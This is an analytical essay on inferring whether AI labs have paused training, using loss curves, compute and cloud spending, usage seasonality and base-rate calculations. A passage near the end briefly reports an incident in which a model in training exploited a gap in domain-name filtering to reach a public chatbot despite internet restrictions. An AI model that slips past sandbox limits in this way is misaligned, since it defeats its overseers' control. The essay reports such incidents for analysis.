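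So the speed-up at OpenAI is probably real, but its size may partly reflect OpenAI's test data or its particular history. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI's history contributed. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, fixed the problem with a model known as Spud in about March 2026, and then used two years of accumulated research and chips all at once. Greg Brockman similarly described Spud as two years of research coming together. A lab that catches up in this way would show a sudden drop after a long flat stretch, even if the methods available to the whole field had improved steadily.

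The Epoch index did not speed up nearly as much in 2026 as the fall in OpenAI's loss did. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested in a research note of 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which could explain why loss broke its trend and the indices didn't. METR describes the idea as a hypothesis, and the note went through less review than its usual reports. At OpenAI, capability rose quickly while loss was flat in 2024 and 2025, but in 2026 loss fell quickly while capability kept to its earlier pace.

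### Testing a report of stalled pretraining

In late 2025 SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run for a widely deployed frontier model since GPT-4o, released in May 2024. Nobody outside the company could check this at the time. OpenAI's spending and computing fleet were growing quickly, and its models kept getting better.

The published record mostly supports the report. If OpenAI had made no progress in pretraining after GPT-4o, later models should have about the same loss, and they do. The loss of o3, released about a year after GPT-4o, is only 0.002 lower, and at the end of 2025 GPT-5.2's loss was still close to GPT-4's.

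The exception is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI finished training and released. Its training loss was 0.028 below GPT-4o's, about the same improvement as from GPT-6.2 Astra to the unreleased model, so the run succeeded by the measure OpenAI relies on. The SemiAnalysis report is correct only if "successful" also means that the model became the basis for OpenAI's main products, and GPT-4.5 did not.

The public record doesn't show why loss stayed flat. OpenAI may have tried to train larger models and failed, as gw believes. It may also have chosen to focus on RL on smaller base models, as it did with GPT-5. Anthropic released three Sonnets with identical loss in the same period, so OpenAI was not the only lab whose loss stayed flat. Identical values also suggest that a lab reused one pretraining run for several products, as OpenAI probably did for GPT-4o and o1.

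SemiAnalysis's information was also nearly out of date. METR's fit breaks in February 2026. If a large pretraining run takes three or four months, as gw assumes, OpenAI must have started the runs behind the improved models by autumn 2025, around the time SemiAnalysis's report came out.

### What loss adds to compute figures

Loss is most useful when a lab's training runs get smaller. If compute and loss both fall, the lab has found better methods, and the smaller run doesn't indicate a slowdown. Claude's loss kept falling during 2026, although most of the year's models took under 10^26 FLOP to train. An outsider who saw only the FLOP figure could have wrongly concluded that the company was holding back.

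A flat loss curve is much weaker evidence. OpenAI's was flat for most of 2023 to 2025 while the company's models improved faster than before. Before suspecting a slowdown, an analyst would also need to see a capability index stay flat for long enough to rule out noise. Even then, the lab might have been slowed by problems it was trying hard to solve, rather than having paused. Flat loss with growing research compute would suggest such problems or a shift to RL. Flat loss, flat capability scores and shrinking research compute together would be hard to explain without a cutback.

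Short pauses don't show up in published training loss. At OpenAI's 2026 pace, the 11 days of its September pause correspond to about 0.005 of loss, a sixth of the drop between its two latest models. The loss of Anthropic's unreleased models fell from 0.238 in August to 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November, with no visible effect from the August pause in RL environments. That fits Anthropic's account that only RL stopped, but it is weak support because the September model may have finished pretraining before the pause began.

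A training-loss curve drawn only from released models would have lagged behind Anthropic's actual progress, because the company's August model was already almost level with Fable 5.2, the strongest model it had released by early December. Such a curve could also keep falling for months after pretraining had stopped, as the lab released finished models one by one.

Both labs have published their records only once so far, before any limit existed. If labs adopt a limit, each will have a reason to report higher loss than it could achieve, and by Kaplan's argument it would lose almost nothing by doing so. A lab making rapid progress under the limit could publish a curve that looks like a slowdown, so an analyst should give a flat curve less weight after a limit takes effect than before.

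## Routine variation in compute and cloud figures

Chip sales, cloud revenue, data-centre spending and token counts come out every quarter or even every day, far more often than pretraining loss, so these are the figures in which people most often think they see a slowdown. Most of their movement has an ordinary cause, such as a school holiday, a late delivery or the start date of a lease. An analyst needs to know how large these ordinary movements are before interpreting a drop.

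### Measuring against the trend

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is about 8% a month. A figure that stays flat for one month is about 7% below that trend, and after a second flat month it is 14% below. A series can therefore slow considerably without ever falling.

The right baseline for comparison differs from one series to another. Epoch AI estimates that the big cloud companies' capital spending grows about 70% a year. Computing power grows faster than spending because chips become roughly 30% more cost-effective each year.

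| Series | Growth per year | Per month | Per quarter | Gap after one flat month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big cloud companies' capital spending | 1.7× | 4.5% | 14% | 4% |
| New AI chip capacity worldwide | 2.5× | 8% | 26% | 7% |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3× | 10% | 32% | 9% |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4× | 12% | 41% | 11% |

The growth rate can change. New chip capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's H100. If an analyst had projected the same growth for another year and actual growth had been 2.5-fold, new capacity would have come in 58% below the projection, even though chipmakers were selling more than ever.

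A slowdown in chip purchases is easier to see in a count of new chips than in a count of all chips. Suppose a lab's fleet has been growing 2.5-fold a year, and the lab then adds the same number of chips this quarter as last. Its purchases have stopped growing, but the fleet still grows by about 20% in the quarter, compared with the usual 26%.

### What a short pause does to a quarterly figure

If a lab stops work that takes 20% of its fleet for two weeks of a 13-week quarter and leaves the chips idle, it loses 0.20 × 2/13, or about 3%, of the quarter's compute. If the fleet is on the 2.5-fold trend, the lab's compute use rises 22% from the previous quarter instead of 26%. If the lab finds other work for half of the idle chips, the loss is 1.5% and growth is 24%. If it finds work for all of them, growth stays at 26%, and extra monitoring of the kind OpenAI introduced in August could raise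 it further.

Even if the lab stopped that work and left the chips idle for the entire quarter, its compute use would be the same as in the previous quarter.

This calculation is for chip-hours, which labs don't publish. The 3% would probably not appear in dollar figures, because a lab owes rent on idle chips too. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure rose from about $6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to nearly $10 billion in the third, the quarter of its August pause. Even if the pause had cut the bill by 3%, the $0.3 billion difference would have been hard to find in a figure that rose by about $4 billion.

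### New chips and late chips

Chip supply grows in steps because new chips arrive in generations. Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100, took over in 2023, and its Blackwell chips followed in early to mid-2025, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia recently began shipping the next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. Epoch AI found some sign that growth in new capacity has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant, and a lull between generations would produce the same pattern.

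When a new chip generation arrives, total computing power can grow faster than the number of chips. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but Epoch AI estimates that their combined computing power doubled because more of them were powerful new models. Counting only chips would have missed about a third of the growth in computing power.

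Chips also take time to install. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it was down to weeks. If an operator on the 2.5-fold trend cuts the time from three months to one, its working fleet becomes about 17% larger than otherwise, without buying more chips. Late deliveries make the working fleet smaller.

### Shortages and chips that change hands

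Chips have been scarce since at least 2025, and the shortage causes capacity to move between companies. In the spring of 2026, xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI had estimated xAI's whole fleet at 600,000 to 700,000 at the end of 2025, so the deal took away nearly half of that compute while xAI was training Grok 5. It added up to 30% to Anthropic's fleet of perhaps a million. Neither change is evidence of how hard either lab was training.

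The same deal shows how prices can make spending a misleading measure of compute. Anthropic may be paying a large premium for the chips, and Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% in 2026. A lab that renewed its contracts at the new price would spend about 30% more on the same number of chips.

When a company is short of chips, it has to choose between customers and research. In January 2026, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that new chips go first to the company's own products, such as its Copilot assistants, then to research teams, and that what is left goes to Azure, the cloud service that rents computing power to other firms. Microsoft reported 39% growth for Azure that quarter, and Hood said it would have been above 40% if Azure had received all the chips that came online in the previous six months. So a cloud division's growth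 can slow because its parent is doing more AI research.

Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the company struggled to serve all its customers. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes frequent outages and failed attempts to free up capacity, which accidentally made Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, less capable at least three times. The company took more than a month to fix one of these problems. Outages reduce the number of tokens served, and a degraded product may score worse on users' own tests. Both can happen while training continues at full speed.

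### Gaps between runs and repeated runs

When a training run ends, the next may not be ready. Labs don't publish their training schedules, so outsiders have to guess how long a normal gap is. Anthropic's record of pretraining loss lists unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. If each had its own pretraining run, the company was finishing one every month or two, and its runs probably overlapped.

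At a lab that does one large run at a time, final training's share of research compute swings widely. The 100-day final run in the earlier example took about 36% of research compute, and its share fell to zero the day after it ended. An outsider with a daily breakdown would see that drop even though nobody had decided to slow down. Total compute use would stay the same because experiments would take over the chips.

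Faults and bad results also make labs repeat work. Suppose a 100-day run goes wrong on day 40 and the lab resumes from a copy it saved on day 35. The run takes 5% more compute than planned and ends five days late. If the lab has to start again from the beginning, the run takes 40% more compute and ends 40 days late. In 2026 Anthropic threw away three days of RL training on Mythos Preview, and OpenAI abandoned a whole run in September. Repeated work adds to total compute, so a lab that had problems can report higher use than one whose run went well. Outsiders notice only that the model is late, which a pause would also cause.

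### Weekends and school holidays

Daily usage figures vary most, and they caused one of the first false alarms. In June 2023, traffic to ChatGPT's website fell by nearly 10% from the month before, according to the web-analytics firm Similarweb. It was the first fall since the chatbot's release, and Futurism wrote that the hype "may have finally reached its peak". Another explanation was that students were on holiday and had no homework. Futurism thought it was impossible to tell without more evidence. Fortune (2023) found the same fall in Google searches and quoted the AI researcher François Chollet, who said that internet use in general "isn't seasonal". If he is right, a summer dip would be specific to tools that people use for school and work.

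By August, traffic had stopped falling in the United States and was falling only very slightly worldwide, according to Similarweb. The share of users aged 18 to 24 had dropped over the summer, especially in the US, so school holidays were probably part of the cause, though the novelty may also have been wearing off. The dip was not a sign of declining compute, since new chip capacity grew sixfold that year and OpenAI's fleet grew about fourfold the year after.

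A similar drop was reported in 2025 using data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to models from many companies and publishes daily token counts. Futurism reported that tokens from OpenAI's models fell 54%, from an average of 79.6 billion a day in May to 36.7 billion in June, with smaller dips at weekends. Daily use peaked at 97.4 billion tokens on 27 May, in the middle of exams. Sherwood News (2025) noted that use stayed low through July and began to recover before term started. In September TechRadar put daily use at about 78 billion tokens.

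The outlets that blamed the school calendar for a drop in ChatGPT use were citing a series that leaves out ChatGPT and counts only requests sent through OpenRouter. OpenRouter's users are mostly developers, who have little reason to stop work in the first week of June. The drop was more than five times as large as the one in ChatGPT's own traffic in 2023. One model, GPT-4.1 Mini, accounted for 26.9 billion of the tokens on 18 September, about a third of the total, so a few large customers switching models could have moved the whole series. The school break may explain some of the halving, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

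### Three tools on one series

The OpenRouter series shows what the standard statistical tools can and can't do.

The simplest way to allow for seasonal variation is to compare each month with the same month a year earlier. If every June is 10% below trend, the dip appears in both figures and cancels out. But an unusual month distorts the comparison a year later. Suppose tokens from OpenAI's models had averaged 80 billion a day in both May and June 2026. May would show almost no growth on the year before and June would show growth of 118%, although use had not changed between the two months.

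Annual comparisons are also slow to show a change. If a series that has been growing 2.5-fold a year stops growing, three months later it is still about twice its level of a year earlier. The comparison also works only if the series still measures the same thing. OpenRouter's total had reached about 250 trillion tokens a month by 2026, and Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* reports that volume from Chinese models rose sevenfold between March and August as developers moved easier tasks to cheaper models. A fall in OpenAI's tokens on OpenRouter might only mean that its customers had gone elsewhere.

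Seasonal decomposition splits a series into parts. For data that grow quickly, the parts multiply:

use = trend × seasonal factor × remainder

To find a weekly pattern, an analyst first takes a seven-day moving average as the trend, which evens out the weekends. The analyst then divides each day's figure by that average and averages the results for each day of the week to get that day's factor. The remainder is whatever the trend and the factors don't explain. If the May 2025 average of 79.6 billion came from 85 billion on each weekday and 66 billion on each weekend day, the weekend factor would be 0.83. A Sunday at 66 billion would then be normal, a Wednesday at 66 billion would be 22% too low, and the peak on Tuesday 27 May would be about 15% above an ordinary weekday.

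The weekly pattern is easy to estimate because a year of data contains 52 Sundays. The yearly pattern is much harder, since even three years of data contain only three Junes. If non-seasonal factors can move a single June's figure 10% either way, the average of three Junes is still uncertain by about 6%, and reducing that to 2% would take 25 years of data. The same problem applies to Christmas and New Year, when offices and schools close at the same time and use should fall.

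Fast growth makes seasonal effects harder to estimate. A 7% seasonal dip in a series that grows 8% a month looks like a flat month, so an analyst must know the trend to work out how far June falls below it. If annual growth could be anywhere from twofold to threefold, the expected rise from May to June is between 6% and 10%, and the estimate of June's seasonal factor shifts by nearly four points depending on the growth rate chosen. A monthly model needs 11 independent seasonal factors and at least two numbers for the trend, which leaves at most 11 degrees of freedom from 24 monthly figures for estimating the noise. The seasonal pattern may also change. If students make up a smaller share of ChatGPT's users than they did in 2023, the summer dip should be smaller too.

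Change-point detection looks for the date on which a series began to behave differently. The analyst tries every date, fits one line to the data before it and another to the data after it, and keeps the date that gives the smallest errors. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the analyst must require a minimum improvement, or the method will find breaks in pure noise. METR's analysis of OpenAI's pretraining loss, which has a break in February 2026, uses this kind of two-line fit. On the OpenRouter series, the method would easily find a break in early June 2025, but it would not show whether students, a large customer or a price change had caused it.

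Whether the method can detect a pause depends on how often the data are reported. Suppose a lab's daily compute use varies by about 10% from day to day after allowing for weekends. The average over two weeks is then uncertain by 10%/√14, or about 2.7%. A pause that idles 20% of the fleet for those two weeks would be easy to detect, because the drop is more than seven times that uncertainty. A 3% drop is only slightly larger than the uncertainty, and chance alone would produce one at least that large in about one two-week period in eight. Real drops are harder to detect than these figures suggest, because one day's use resembles the next, so two weeks of data hold less information than 14 independent readings.

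A pause in training that barely shows in a quarterly compute total would be clear in daily figures if the lab left the chips idle. Outsiders don't have daily compute figures, only daily counts of customers' tokens, which may not fall when training pauses.

### Leases and accounting quarters

Cloud companies' accounts are more rigorous than token counts, but their figures still depend on when entries are recorded. Microsoft, which has long supplied OpenAI with computing power, explains the changes in its spending each quarter. Its capital spending covers buildings, chips and finance leases, which are long rentals that accounting rules treat as purchases. Microsoft records the full value of a finance lease in the quarter when the lease begins, so if a large data centre is ready on 2 April instead of 30 March, years of rent move from one quarter to the next.

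| Quarter | Capital spending | Of which finance leases | Azure's growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | $37.5 billion | $6.7 billion | 39% |
| January to March 2026 | $31.9 billion | $4.7 billion | 40% |
| July to September 2026 | $45.2 billion | $7.4 billion | 48% |

Microsoft's capital spending fell 15% from the previous quarter in early 2026. The company had warned of a fall three months earlier, and attributed it to "normal variability" in construction and to the timing of leases. Finance leases account for $2 billion of the $5.6 billion drop. Cash paid for property and equipment rose that quarter, from $29.9 billion to $30.9 billion. Total spending was also 49% higher than the $21.4 billion of early 2025, which supports reading the fall as routine variation.

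Microsoft then forecast spending of more than $40 billion for the next quarter, including about $5 billion from higher component prices. As much as 60% of the forecast increase would therefore come from higher prices rather than more chips.

Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the quarter to September 2026, after telling investors to expect more than $50 billion, as Martin (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*. It blamed late deliveries of capacity that it rents from other companies. Shares in two of those suppliers, CoreWeave and Nebius, slipped, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft's Surging Cloud Sales Show AI Spending Paying Off*. The late deliveries had cut spending to about 10% below the expected figure, three times the percentage that the two-week stop in the calculation above would take off a lab's quarterly compute. Azure still grew 48%,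 partly because engineers had got more work out of the chips it already had, as Hood explained in *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

Bookings, the value of the contracts that customers sign, vary even more. Microsoft's commercial bookings rose 230% from a year earlier in the last quarter of 2025, when OpenAI made a very large commitment to Azure. They fell 4% in the next quarter, but would have risen 7% without OpenAI.

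A cloud company's revenue is also a poor way to track one lab. Microsoft's commercial arrangements with OpenAI brought in $10 billion in the quarter to September, about 11% of its revenue. Microsoft's revenue grew 19% that quarter, and would have been only about 2% lower if OpenAI had paid a fifth less.

### Microsoft's cancelled leases, 2025

The best-known false alarm of this kind began on Friday 21 February 2025, when analysts at TD Cowen, a US brokerage, published a research note about Microsoft. They had learned from suppliers that the company had cancelled US data-centre leases totalling "a couple of hundred megawatts", let agreements for more than a gigawatt at larger sites lapse, and walked away from several deals of about 100 megawatts each. It had also stopped turning preliminary agreements into leases, as Meta had done earlier when it was cutting its capital spending. *Microsoft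 cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says* (Vlastelica and Purnell, 2025) reports the analysts' first interpretation, that Microsoft might be "in an oversupply position". The analysts stressed that this was only their reading and that they had learned less about the reasons than they would have liked.

The idea seemed plausible because DeepSeek had just released a strong model that it said had cost far less than American ones, and investors were asking whether anyone needed so many data centres. Shares in Schneider Electric and Siemens Energy, which supply electrical equipment, fell.

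By Monday the analysts had changed their explanation, saying that OpenAI was turning to other suppliers, including Oracle, and that the effect on demand for data centres was "net neutral". In January Microsoft had given up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in return for a right of first refusal, and OpenAI had announced a joint venture with SoftBank to spend at least $100 billion on data centres and other AI infrastructure. Microsoft declined to comment on the note, but repeated that it would spend more than $80 billion on infrastructure in the fiscal year to June.

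A month later, a report of larger cutbacks renewed the alarm. On 26 March, TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had dropped or deferred projects in the US and Europe amounting to 2 gigawatts, according to DCD (2025), a data-centre trade publication. This time the analysts could also say who had taken the space. According to Fidelity's *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe*, Google had stepped in abroad and Meta in the US. If the industry had been building too much, rivals would have had little reason to take over the sites.

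Microsoft reported its results on 30 April. Azure had grown 33%. Capital spending was slightly lower than expected because of the timing of lease deliveries, and the half-year forecast was unchanged. Microsoft (2025) had hoped to have enough AI capacity to meet demand by the end of June, but now expected to run short beyond that date. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told analysts that the company had been adjusting its building and leasing for 10 to 15 years and that "you all pay a lot more attention" now. He wanted to avoid having too much capacity in one region, or the wrong kind as AI work shifted from pretraining towards models that compute more while answering. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, added that some of these decisions take five to seven years to produce a working data centre.

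A company that is cutting back has an incentive to call it fine-tuning, so these explanations are weaker evidence than what happened next. Microsoft spent $104 billion on capital projects in the three quarters from July 2025 to March 2026, well above what it had planned for the whole previous fiscal year. In April 2026 it was still short of capacity and expected to remain so until at least the end of the year.

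TD Cowen's facts were largely right, since Microsoft did not deny dropping the leases. But it was a mistake to treat one buyer's leases as a measure of demand for AI, and they were an even worse measure of OpenAI's compute. Microsoft gave up 2 gigawatts, more than OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025, but those sites were for future use. OpenAI was getting its chips elsewhere, and its capacity tripled in 2025.

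## Base rates: how often labs pause

Ordinary explanations, like the one for Microsoft's dropped leases, are usually right because ordinary dips happen far more often than pauses. Suppose labs always go quiet when they pause, and also go unusually quiet in one month out of ten for ordinary reasons. If two out of 200 monthly observations of individual labs included a pause, an analyst would see two quiet months caused by pauses and about 20 with ordinary causes. Only about one in eleven quiet months would be caused by a pause.

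The base rate of pauses is how often they have happened in comparable cases, before any new evidence is weighed. To estimate it for AI labs, an analyst counts pauses over a set period, and the count depends heavily on which events the analyst includes.

### Choosing what to count

The number of pauses depends on the reference class, meaning the set of cases treated as comparable. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed three pauses between August and November 2026. If only pauses of a month or more count, there may be none, because OpenAI's lasted two weeks and 11 days and Anthropic said only that its pause lasted "several weeks". If only pauses that stopped a lab's largest run count, there is probably one, OpenAI's in September, when it stopped all training of its most capable models.

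Counting delays adds Anthropic's later start for its next pretraining run, for a total of four events, and counting holds as well adds OpenAI's hold on its largest planned RL run, for a total of five. People who discuss these events often mix the categories. For example, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) links to an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the company had "delayed" the run. The resolution rules for a forecasting question on whether a lab will pause have to specify which events count, or forecasters will be answering different questions.

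The class of "any disclosed stop" needs a minimum duration. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, staff must pause a training run or evaluation if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a safety alert was false. If OpenAI published every such pause, the class could become large, and few of the stops in it would be related to a slowdown.

### From the open letter to July 2026

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, and thousands of signatories called for a six-month pause in an open letter. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the pause would apply to training models larger than GPT-4, and that other research and existing products could continue. A lab that paused in response would have had strong reason to announce it.

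Five labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, now SpaceXAI) over the 40 months from April 2023 to July 2026 make 200 lab-months, and there is no sign that any of them disclosed a pause in that time. A year after its letter calling for a pause, the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that none had happened. Fortune described OpenAI's two-week stop in August 2026 as the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety, and Nolan called Anthropic the second leading lab to reveal a pause. The evidence on Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI is thinner because it is mostly a lack of reports. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said only that OpenAI's slowdown "may be" the first public example of a lab slowing a model over cyber concerns.

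Some events in those 40 months look like pauses but fall outside the definition. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos from February to June 2026 and the US government's order in June restricted customer access, not training. Anthropic's April freeze on its RL environments was not a pause either. Even if it had been, an analyst counting pauses on 31 July would have found none, because Anthropic had not yet disclosed the freeze.

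This count uses the date each event was disclosed. OpenAI's two-week pause could have begun as early as 19 July, so a count by start date might put it in the earlier period.

### Altman's remarks in 2023

The hardest case came within weeks of the letter, an early version of which claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. Sam Altman, speaking by video to an event at MIT in April 2023, replied, "We are not, and won't for some time", Gizmodo reported. In May he told a US Senate hearing, under oath, that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months. In June he said the company was "nowhere close" to starting and still needed new ideas first, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). He also mentioned safety audits.

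The six-month pause the signatories requested would have ended in late September 2023. By Altman's account, OpenAI would not start GPT-5 before mid-November, so for that one model it was waiting longer than they had asked. An outsider could not have told whether a lab was quietly complying or had nothing ready to train.

The count leaves out Altman's remarks because they do not describe a pause. They most likely describe an ordinary gap between model generations. No GPT-5 run was under way, and Altman did not suggest that one was due. His main reason for not training GPT-5 was that the research was not ready. This was not a delay either, because OpenAI had never given a starting date. OpenAI also remained free to train other models larger than GPT-4 under a different name.

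The episode also included an early false positive from chip data. In February 2023, Morgan Stanley used Nvidia's sales figures to claim that GPT-5 was already in training, but Altman contradicted this two months later.

### The calculation

If labs made no pauses in 200 lab-months, the observed rate would be zero, but the true rate could still be higher. An analyst can estimate the true rate with a Poisson model, which treats pauses as independent events with a constant average rate of λ per lab-month. The chance of no pauses in t lab-months is then e^(−λt). Because λ is unknown, the analyst starts with a probability distribution over possible rates, called a prior, and updates it with the observed count.

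The Jeffreys prior is a standard choice when there is little to go on. Its effect here is to add half an event to the count. After k events in T lab-months, the analyst's belief about λ follows a gamma distribution with shape k + 0.5 and rate T. Averaging e^(−λt) over that distribution gives:

chance of no event in t further lab-months = (T / (T + t))^(k + 0.5)

By the end of July 2026, there had been no pauses (k = 0) in 200 lab-months (T = 200). The next year would add 5 × 12 = 60 lab-months, so the chance of at least one pause in that year was 1 − (200/260)^0.5, or about 12%.

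Because the record contains no events, the forecast depends heavily on the assumptions. A uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, adds a whole event instead of half and gives 23%. Counting Altman's 2023 remarks as a pause, which is disputed, would make k equal to 1 and nearly triple the original forecast, to 33%.

By the end of November 2026, T had reached 220 lab-months. The table gives the chance of at least one new event at the five labs over the next three months (15 lab-months). One column uses the whole record since April 2023, and the other uses only the 20 lab-months from August to November 2026.

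| Reference class | Events | Whole record (220 lab-months) | Latest four months (20 lab-months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses of a month or more | 0 | 3% | 24% |
| Pauses of the largest run | 1 | 9% | 57% |
| All pauses | 3 | 21% | 86% |
| Pauses and delays | 4 | 26% | 92% |
| Pauses, delays and holds | 5 | 30% | 95% |

The 24% in the top row comes almost entirely from the prior, because 20 lab-months without an event provide little information about the rate. If Anthropic's "several weeks" lasted a full month, that row would match the one below it. The threshold for counting something as a pause or delay is also lower than it looks. If Anthropic moved the start of its pretraining run from January to February, that alone would count as a new delay.

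The number of labs doesn't affect these group forecasts as long as the analyst observes every lab for the same period. The ratio T / (T + t) is 220/235 with five labs and 88/94 with two, which are equal. Adding a lab that never pauses lowers the average rate per lab but doesn't change the chance of a pause somewhere in the group. For individual labs, based on the whole record, the chance of a new pause within three months is 15% for OpenAI, which has disclosed two pauses, 9% for Anthropic, which has disclosed one, and 3% each for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

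### Why the two columns disagree

If the rate of pauses had been constant, each pause would have been equally likely to fall in any of the 44 months, and the chance that all three fell in the last four would be (4/44)^3, or 1 in 1,331. Choosing August as the dividing line after seeing the events makes the clustering look somewhat more striking than it is, but the rate almost certainly rose.

The events also shared causes, but the Poisson model assumes they are independent. OpenAI's disclosure of its July incident prompted Anthropic to investigate its own evaluations. Anthropic then found incidents and paused some RL. Both companies traced part of the problem to flaws in their RL environments. Counting these two pauses as one event raises the chance of such a cluster under a constant rate to 1 in 121, and lowers the forecasts for new pauses to 15% based on the whole record and 75% based on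 the latest four months.

OpenAI's September pause followed a separate but similar incident. A model in training found a gap in the filtering of domain-name lookups and used it to query a public chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. In the paragraph that StanislavKrym quoted, Amodei wrote that no incident had caused Anthropic's delay and that the company had acted "proactively". An incident doesn't always lead to a disclosed pause. Axios listed Meta alongside Anthropic as having reported similar problems, but Meta has not announced a pause.

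The rate of pauses could now rise or fall. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that OpenAI resumed training its most capable models without internet access. That should prevent repeats of the July and September incidents. But both labs have adopted rules that make some stops routine. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. This restricts the use of a finished model but doesn't stop training. Amodei also wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at every frontier lab. Depending on how legislators wrote such a law, stops could become as frequent as new models.

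Weighting the two columns equally gives about a 53% chance of another disclosed pause by the end of February 2027. The weights are a matter of judgement, but neither column is credible by itself. Relying on the whole record assumes that 2024 is a guide to 2027, and relying on the latest four months assumes that the aftermath of one bad summer is normal.

Base rates had already failed once that summer. At the end of July, the formula gave less than a 5% chance of a disclosed pause within four months, but OpenAI disclosed its first pause on 18 August. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*, published on 31 July, had judged a slowdown more likely than not, citing the incidents and the July letter on pacing. Its "slowdown" was broader than a pause, since it included limits on releases, but it also said that companies might slow development. Labs' stated policies would have been misleading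 too, since Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February and stopped part of its RL training within about six months.

### Pauses that nobody disclosed

All these figures forecast disclosed pauses. An analyst who wants to know whether a lab has stopped needs the rate for all pauses, which is at least as high. If labs disclose only a fraction of their pauses, the analyst can multiply T by that fraction. For example, if labs had disclosed half of their pauses before August 2026, the 200 quiet lab-months would have counted as 100, and the chance of a pause in the following year, disclosed or not, would have been 21% instead of 12%.

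The count can also miss pauses for a few weeks because of the disclosure lag. On 21 August, ten days before Anthropic disclosed its own pause, Heath (2026) was still asking in *Will Anthropic slow down?* what would make the company "tap the brakes".

Labs may also have become more willing to disclose pauses. Nolan observed that OpenAI and Anthropic now appeared to be competing to show which was more attuned to safety concerns, and a company in that contest gains from announcing a pause it might once have kept quiet. This could explain part of the jump from zero to three, but not most of it. At the recent rate of three pauses in 20 lab-months, the five labs would have had about 30 in the earlier 200. It is hard to believe they hid all 30, given how much else leaked from them in those years.

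### The chance that a lab is paused today

The chance that a particular lab is paused on a given day depends on how long pauses last as well as how often they begin, so a forecast of new pauses is not enough to estimate it. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 14 and 11 days. If Anthropic's lasted about 28, the three total about 53 days.

From August to November, the five labs were in a disclosed pause on 53 of 610 lab-days, so a lab picked at random on a random day had about a 9% chance of being in one. The chance was about 22% for OpenAI and Anthropic alone, and 0.8% for all five labs over the whole record since April 2023. On most of those 53 days, only part of a lab's training was paused. Even at the height of the cluster, an analyst who knew nothing else should have expected each of those two labs to be training normally on any given day.

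### How often models are late for other reasons

Outsiders often suspect a pause when a lab has not released a model for a while, but to judge that they need to know how long the usual gap is. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in the last week of July 2026, Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The gaps were about eight weeks and just under seven, so a month without a new Claude model is normal. The August pause fell in the longer gap, but with only two gaps to compare, the extra week could easily be chance.

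Gaps between releases were much longer a few years ago. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-4o in May 2024, GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025, with gaps of 14, nine and six months. Averaging these with the 2026 figures would make almost any gap look normal, so an analyst should use recent gaps from the same lab.

The choice of reference class matters for releases too. In December 2024, Understanding AI noted that Google had not released a new large model since announcing Gemini 1.0 Ultra more than a year earlier. But Google had announced the mid-sized Gemini 1.5 Pro in February, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash in May and Gemini 2.0 Flash in December. Someone tracking only Google's largest models would have seen no new releases for a year, even though Google was releasing smaller models every few months.

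Announced models are also often late. Anthropic promised two Claude 3.5 models for late 2024, but released only Haiku and never Opus. Amodei would say only that Opus was coming "at some point", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. Google planned to launch the flagship version of its latest Gemini model in June 2026 but still had not released it in August, according to The Indian Express' *Google AI chief Demis Hassabis becomes Alphabet chief scientist in leadership shakeup*. Two of these three models slipped, but the true share is probably lower, because journalists write about late models more often than punctual ones.

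Release dates can slip without a pause because, by Amodei's account, a model goes through several stages and a problem at any of them can delay it. Pretraining can take months, and fine-tuning, internal tests and outside audits follow. He said the hardest parts usually involved software and speed, and that a model's personality can change unpredictably from one version to the next.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have not disclosed a pause in 44 months, so a missed launch date at any of them is still far more likely to be an ordinary delay than a pause. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the two explanations are now much closer in frequency.

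## Indicators: weighing signs of a pause

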